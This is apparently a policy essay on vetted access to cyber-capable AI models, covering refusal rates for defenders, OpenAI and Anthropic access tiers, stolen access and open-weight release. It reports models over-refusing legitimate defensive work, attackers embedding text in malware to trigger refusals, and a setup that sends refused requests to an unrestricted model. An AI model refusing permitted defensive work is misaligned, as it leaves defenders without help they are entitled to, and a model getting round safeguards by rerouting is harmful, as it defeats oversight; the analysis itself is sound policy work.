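According to WWT, some attackers now put text in their malware to trigger refusals when a defender asks a model to examine it. A provider could reduce this problem by rating what the user wants done with the malware separately from what it contains.

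When attackers and defenders send the same request, its content isn't enough to decide whether to answer. Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a certain question is an attacker, and an answer saves each honest user ten minutes. The 999 honest users together save about 167 hours. Answering is worthwhile only if the extra harm the attacker does with the answer is worth less than those 167 hours.

Now suppose the provider verifies its users' identities, and only one in 100,000 of those who pass is an attacker. Answering is then worthwhile unless the attacker does more than about 16,700 hours' worth of harm. The provider can safely answer much more dangerous questions without getting any better at judging the questions themselves. Linder and colleagues accept this point and suggest different refusal policies for users at different levels of verification.

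### OpenAI's vetted access

OpenAI's vetting system, Trusted Access for Cyber, unlocks models that the company offers through a wider programme called Daybreak. Both individuals and organisations can apply. According to OpenAI's June 2026 help page, *Trusted Access for Cyber*, the company may ask applicants about their security work, their organisation's abilities and the account they plan to use. OpenAI reviews each request before enabling access, but the page gives no deadline for a decision.

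OpenAI introduced two levels of access in August. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the first, Daybreak Blue, which removes the filters around GPT-5.6 Sol. It also describes Daybreak Red, which provides GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less. OpenAI verifies members' identities, makes them attest that their work is lawful, and monitors what they do. Since September it has also required individual members to log in with a physical security key.

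Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders faced high refusal rates before this change. Blue may not help defenders who do offensive work. OpenAI measured how often its models completed requests for advanced work, such as chaining exploits or bypassing a login.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
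| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue had almost no effect here because the model still had the refusals it learned in training. Kassianik and colleagues saw a much bigger change on their hacking puzzles. GPT-5.6 Sol solved most of them once their account had passed the first level of OpenAI's verification. The model may refuse much less often when given a self-contained puzzle than when asked to attack something that looks like a real system. Blue might therefore help a member who investigates break-ins a lot but a red teamer hardly at all.

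Red members may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and some safeguards still apply. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, published in November, introduces a newer model that the company trained to stay within the limits a researcher sets. This training could protect a client from an agent that enters the wrong network by mistake, but it won't stop a dishonest member who deliberately sets the wrong limits.

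In June, ordinary members could not use their access to serve customers, which ruled out much of a security firm's work. That month OpenAI also began a partner programme that lets approved vendors build trusted access into products and services, as Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports. By August the partners included Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks. A five-person consultancy may find it much harder to become a partner than these large companies did.

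Small firms may also hesitate to accept the contract. OpenAI's terms require most customers to cover the costs of third-party claims if anyone uses their approved credentials in violation of the agreement, and the usual limits on a customer's liability don't apply. One such claim could bankrupt a small firm, while a large company can insure against it.

### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

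Anthropic greatly expanded its vetted access in October 2026, when it added Mythos models to its Cyber Verification Program and divided the programme into three tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Main work unlocked | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Penetration testing, red teaming, writing exploits | Attacks on critical infrastructure, with permission |
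| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, but now taking longer | None |

Individuals need a paid account and a government identity document, and may have to take a live photograph of themselves. Organisations provide their legal details. Anthropic also requires applicants to confirm that they protect their accounts. Applicants for Red Team Access must carry out background checks and use devices that their organisation controls. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government.

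Some work remains forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and anything with a stated malicious purpose. Anthropic also warns that approved members may still get some refusals for work their tier allows.

Defense Access addresses many of the complaints that defenders made in the summer. It covers malware analysis and incident response, which Hugging Face's responders couldn't get done, and confirming that a flaw is real, which NCC Group's Chris Anley called essential. An independent researcher can now apply to use a Mythos model for this work. When Anthropic first offered Mythos Preview in April, Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported that only about 40 organisations had access.

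Small firms still find it difficult to qualify for offensive work, and individuals who work alone can't qualify, however skilled they are. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a public record of finding flaws needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with offensive security certificates, and proof of recent work.

Even an approved testing firm can't immediately use the model for its clients. Once approved, it has to apply again for each service it sells. If Anthropic met its targets of two weeks for the first decision and about one week for the second, the firm would wait about three weeks, and reviews are currently slower than that. That delay is manageable for a firm that plans its tests months ahead, but too long for one that a client calls during an attack. War on the Rocks, a defence and security publication, has published a proposal for emergency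 admission during major incidents, which would help if the checks could be done in hours.

Anthropic lists other reasons it may turn an organisation down. It considers whether a government could force the organisation to hand over its access, and is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These are sensible ways to keep a powerful model from hostile governments, but they also mean that an honest security team can lose access because of the country where it works.

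Neither company's help page gives the number of members, so it's impossible to calculate what share of defenders these programmes have relieved.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could repair the world's most important software first. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) puts the original membership at about 50, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. The June expansion added companies in power, water, healthcare and communications. Existing members are moving to the Specialized tier of the Cyber Verification Program and don't need new approval for the models they already use.

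Most of the world's defenders could not take part. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) lists a few foreign and international bodies that had been given or offered access, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the European Union, but notes that other countries had none. The US export controls then showed how fragile foreign access was. According to Fortune (2026), the order covered every foreign national, even Anthropic employees without US citizenship. Foreign access has since grown in some places. In September, OpenAI offered Daybreak to the Ukrainian government to help protect civilian infrastructure from persistent Russian attacks.

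### Theft of vetted access

Vetted access does not help attackers if everyone who passes the vetting is honest and keeps their account secure. This condition was not met for Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that members of a private online forum gained access to the model through someone who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. Fortune (2026) adds that the group was still using it about two weeks later, though reportedly not for cyberattacks. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had spread beyond the contractor's systems.

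If the group had been criminals, defenders would have had less than a day's head start. The case also weakens the evidence from the criminal gang's failed attempt to access an unreleased Claude model. A model restricted to a few users is probably harder to steal than one on general sale, but perhaps not by much if a contractor can access it.

The risk of an attacker gaining access grows with the number of members. Suppose each organisation has a 1% chance each year of letting an attacker into its account. With 50 members, the chance that at least one does so that year is about 39% (1 − 0.99^50), and with 200 members it is about 87%. A programme large enough to relieve most defenders would almost certainly let an attacker in at some point, so it matters how quickly the provider notices and how much the intruder can do before then.

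Anthropic's account rules should help against stolen keys. Members' API keys must expire within seven days, whereas affiliates of ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks. From 15 December the company will stop accepting API keys for Defense Access. The rules do less to stop dishonest insiders. One of the Chinese hackers Anthropic identified had been interviewing for a job at a security company, the kind of employer that might well qualify for vetted access.

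A provider can also give defenders a model's results without letting them use the model directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that uses Mythos 5 to look for flaws in a company's code and suggest repairs. Customers receive the findings but can't ask the model for an exploit. Other companies are building Mythos 5 into their own security products in the same way.

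This arrangement is promising for teams that mainly need to find and fix flaws. It gives attackers less than direct access would, but someone who scanned widely used open-source code would still learn where its flaws were. It also does little for a responder with an unusual piece of malware, who needs to ask questions that the product's designers didn't foresee.

### Access for those who can't use it

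The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued for this kind of selective access before Mythos existed. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) write in *Beyond Glasswing* that their 2025 report introduced the term "differential access" for shaping who can use AI's hacking abilities so that defenders gain more than attackers. Under this approach, a developer would promote low-risk capabilities, control access to riskier ones, and give only a few defenders access to the most dangerous.

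Since restricting a model only delays attackers, Ee and Kraprayoon argue that the developer should use the delay to get the model to the defenders whose work protects the most people. The 2025 report proposed small coalitions of AI developers and major software companies to test and patch important code, and Glasswing later took a similar form.

Ee and Kraprayoon think Glasswing solved only part of the problem. Its first members were mostly large American firms, which were already good at security. Hospitals, water companies and ports often have old systems and few specialists, so access to a powerful model may be of little use to them. They need both tools that work with their equipment and people who can install them. Ee and Kraprayoon cite an American programme that is spending more than $40 million on tools to find and patch flaws in hospital systems.

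A hospital with nobody to read a model's answers gains nothing when a provider removes the model's refusals. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* addresses this with a $1 billion commitment, announced in September, to subsidise access, training and technical support for essential services. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt, in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*, want the US government to run its own programme because they consider the companies' efforts too limited.

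The R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, disagrees with the emphasis on tiers. It argues that security still depends on defenders finding and patching flaws, and that there are better ways to improve it than restricting the best tools. Ee and Kraprayoon also want faster patching, so the dispute is over whether defenders can patch enough before attackers get the same tools.

### A model that defenders run themselves

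Defenders who can't get vetted access, or can't wait for it, can keep an open-weight model ready. Cisco Talos recommends this in its August 2026 essay on the "safety penalty", its name for the time defenders lose when safeguards interrupt legitimate work. The essay sets out four options.

| Option | Hardware | Skill and upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Run a model on the team's own processors or a private cloud | High initial cost, and possibly months of waiting | Specialists whom most security teams don't employ |
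| Put a chosen model on servers that another company manages | No purchase, but private capacity is often scarce | Much less, because the host runs the servers |
| Use a hosted model and send refused requests to a smaller model without restrictions | Little at first | Software that detects refusals, and two systems to maintain |
| Share a model among organisations in one industry | Members split the cost, but may all need it at once | Members must agree on rules for its use |

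Talos gives no prices, but a rough calculation shows why the first option is expensive. A model with a trillion parameters takes up about 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a team would need at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to load it. Quantising the model to half a byte per parameter, further than Hugging Face did, would reduce this to seven, perhaps with some loss of quality.

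Renting servers avoids most of this cost, but the team has to read the contract carefully. Talos warns that a team using shared servers can again face filters, this time the host's, and the risk of exposing confidential data. A responder whose logs contain stolen passwords may not be able to accept that risk.

The third option looks best for most teams. In tests by Kassianik and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 93.9% on security investigations and the open-weight DeepSeek v4 Flash scored 73.0%. We can treat these scores as the share of requests each model can complete, and suppose that a team sends 500 requests a day, of which the hosted model refuses 10%.

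| Arrangement | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| Hosted model only | 423 |
| Open-weight model only | 365 |
| Hosted model, with refused requests sent to the open-weight model | 459 |

Sending refused requests to an open-weight model recovers most of the work lost to refusals, but replacing the hosted model entirely leaves the team worse off than accepting the refusals. The open-weight model alone would be better only if the hosted model refused more than about 22% of requests. A stronger open-weight model would lower that threshold.

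Talos is less convincing when it argues that defenders now accept restrictions "without getting a capability edge in return". This may be roughly true of finding flaws, but GLM-5.2 was far behind the best American models at exploiting them. Talos also claims that state-sponsored attackers moved to their own models after providers banned them. That is plausible, but Anthropic's published cases contain no clear example.

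An open-weight fallback gives attackers almost nothing, since they can already download the same weights, which makes it safer than any form of vetted access. Only the shared industry model adds much risk, because the members might train it on their own knowledge of attacks and make it more capable than any public model. They would then have to protect it from theft, like any other restricted model.

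This remedy is limited because a fallback can never be better than the best open-weight model. Defenders can use one to rescue an investigation, but it can't give an ordinary penetration tester the abilities of GPT-6 Astra.

### Releasing strong weights

If a developer published the weights of its best model, defenders would need no identity check, accreditation or permission to serve clients, and no government could cut off the copies they had downloaded. This would most help the people whom vetted access serves worst, such as skilled testers who work alone and security teams in countries that Anthropic considers risky, though many of them would still have to rent processors to run the model.

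Releasing the weights would also free every attacker from monitoring, bans and refusals, and the developer couldn't recall them if the release went badly. Defenders would lose any head start on fixing the flaws the model can find, because attackers would get it on the same day.

How much attackers gain from an open-weight release depends on what they can already download. If an American company now released the weights of a model no better than Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers would gain little. Some defenders would gain a lot, because their employers forbid Chinese software, while criminals face no such rule. The asymmetry claim supports open release most strongly in this situation.

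A developer would have to make the comparison separately for each skill, because a new model that matched Kimi K3.1 Pro at attacking networks could still give attackers something new if it wrote better exploits.

Releasing a model that is more capable than existing open models would give attackers something new, since they can't yet download anything with GPT-6 Astra's hacking ability. The claim that refusals burden defenders more than attackers assumes that attackers already have equal access, but publishing Astra's weights would be what gave it to them.

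Supporters of release can reply that some attackers will get the model anyway, through a jailbreak, a stolen account or a spy. They have a point, and the earlier example of 1,000 flaws shows how much this access matters. Suppose vetted defenders fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, and the rate rises to 30% once everyone has the model. Suppose also that if the model is restricted, everyone gets a similar open-weight model after seven months. The table adds up the flaws still open to attackers in each month, so a flaw that stays open for three months counts three times.

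| | Attackers have no access for seven months | Attackers have access from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted for seven months | 1,594 | 6,811 |
| Open from the start | 3,333 | 3,333 |

Compared with open release, restriction halves attackers' opportunities if it works, but doubles them if every attacker has the model anyway, because most defenders are working without it. The two policies are equal when a third of attackers have access, however long the delay. That third is the slower repair rate divided by the faster one (10% ÷ 30%). If open release raised the rate only to 15%, restriction would be better until two-thirds of attackers had access.

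Nobody knows the real share, and it must differ between kinds of attacker. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that most assessments expect China to have comparable models in slightly less than a year, if it doesn't already. A restriction may therefore do little against Chinese intelligence while still keeping the model from most criminals. The calculation also treats all attackers as equally dangerous and leaves out those who would take up hacking only because the model was free.

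A developer that is unsure whether to release a model's weights could wait until other open-weight models are as capable. Releasing the weights then would give defenders another option and add little risk.
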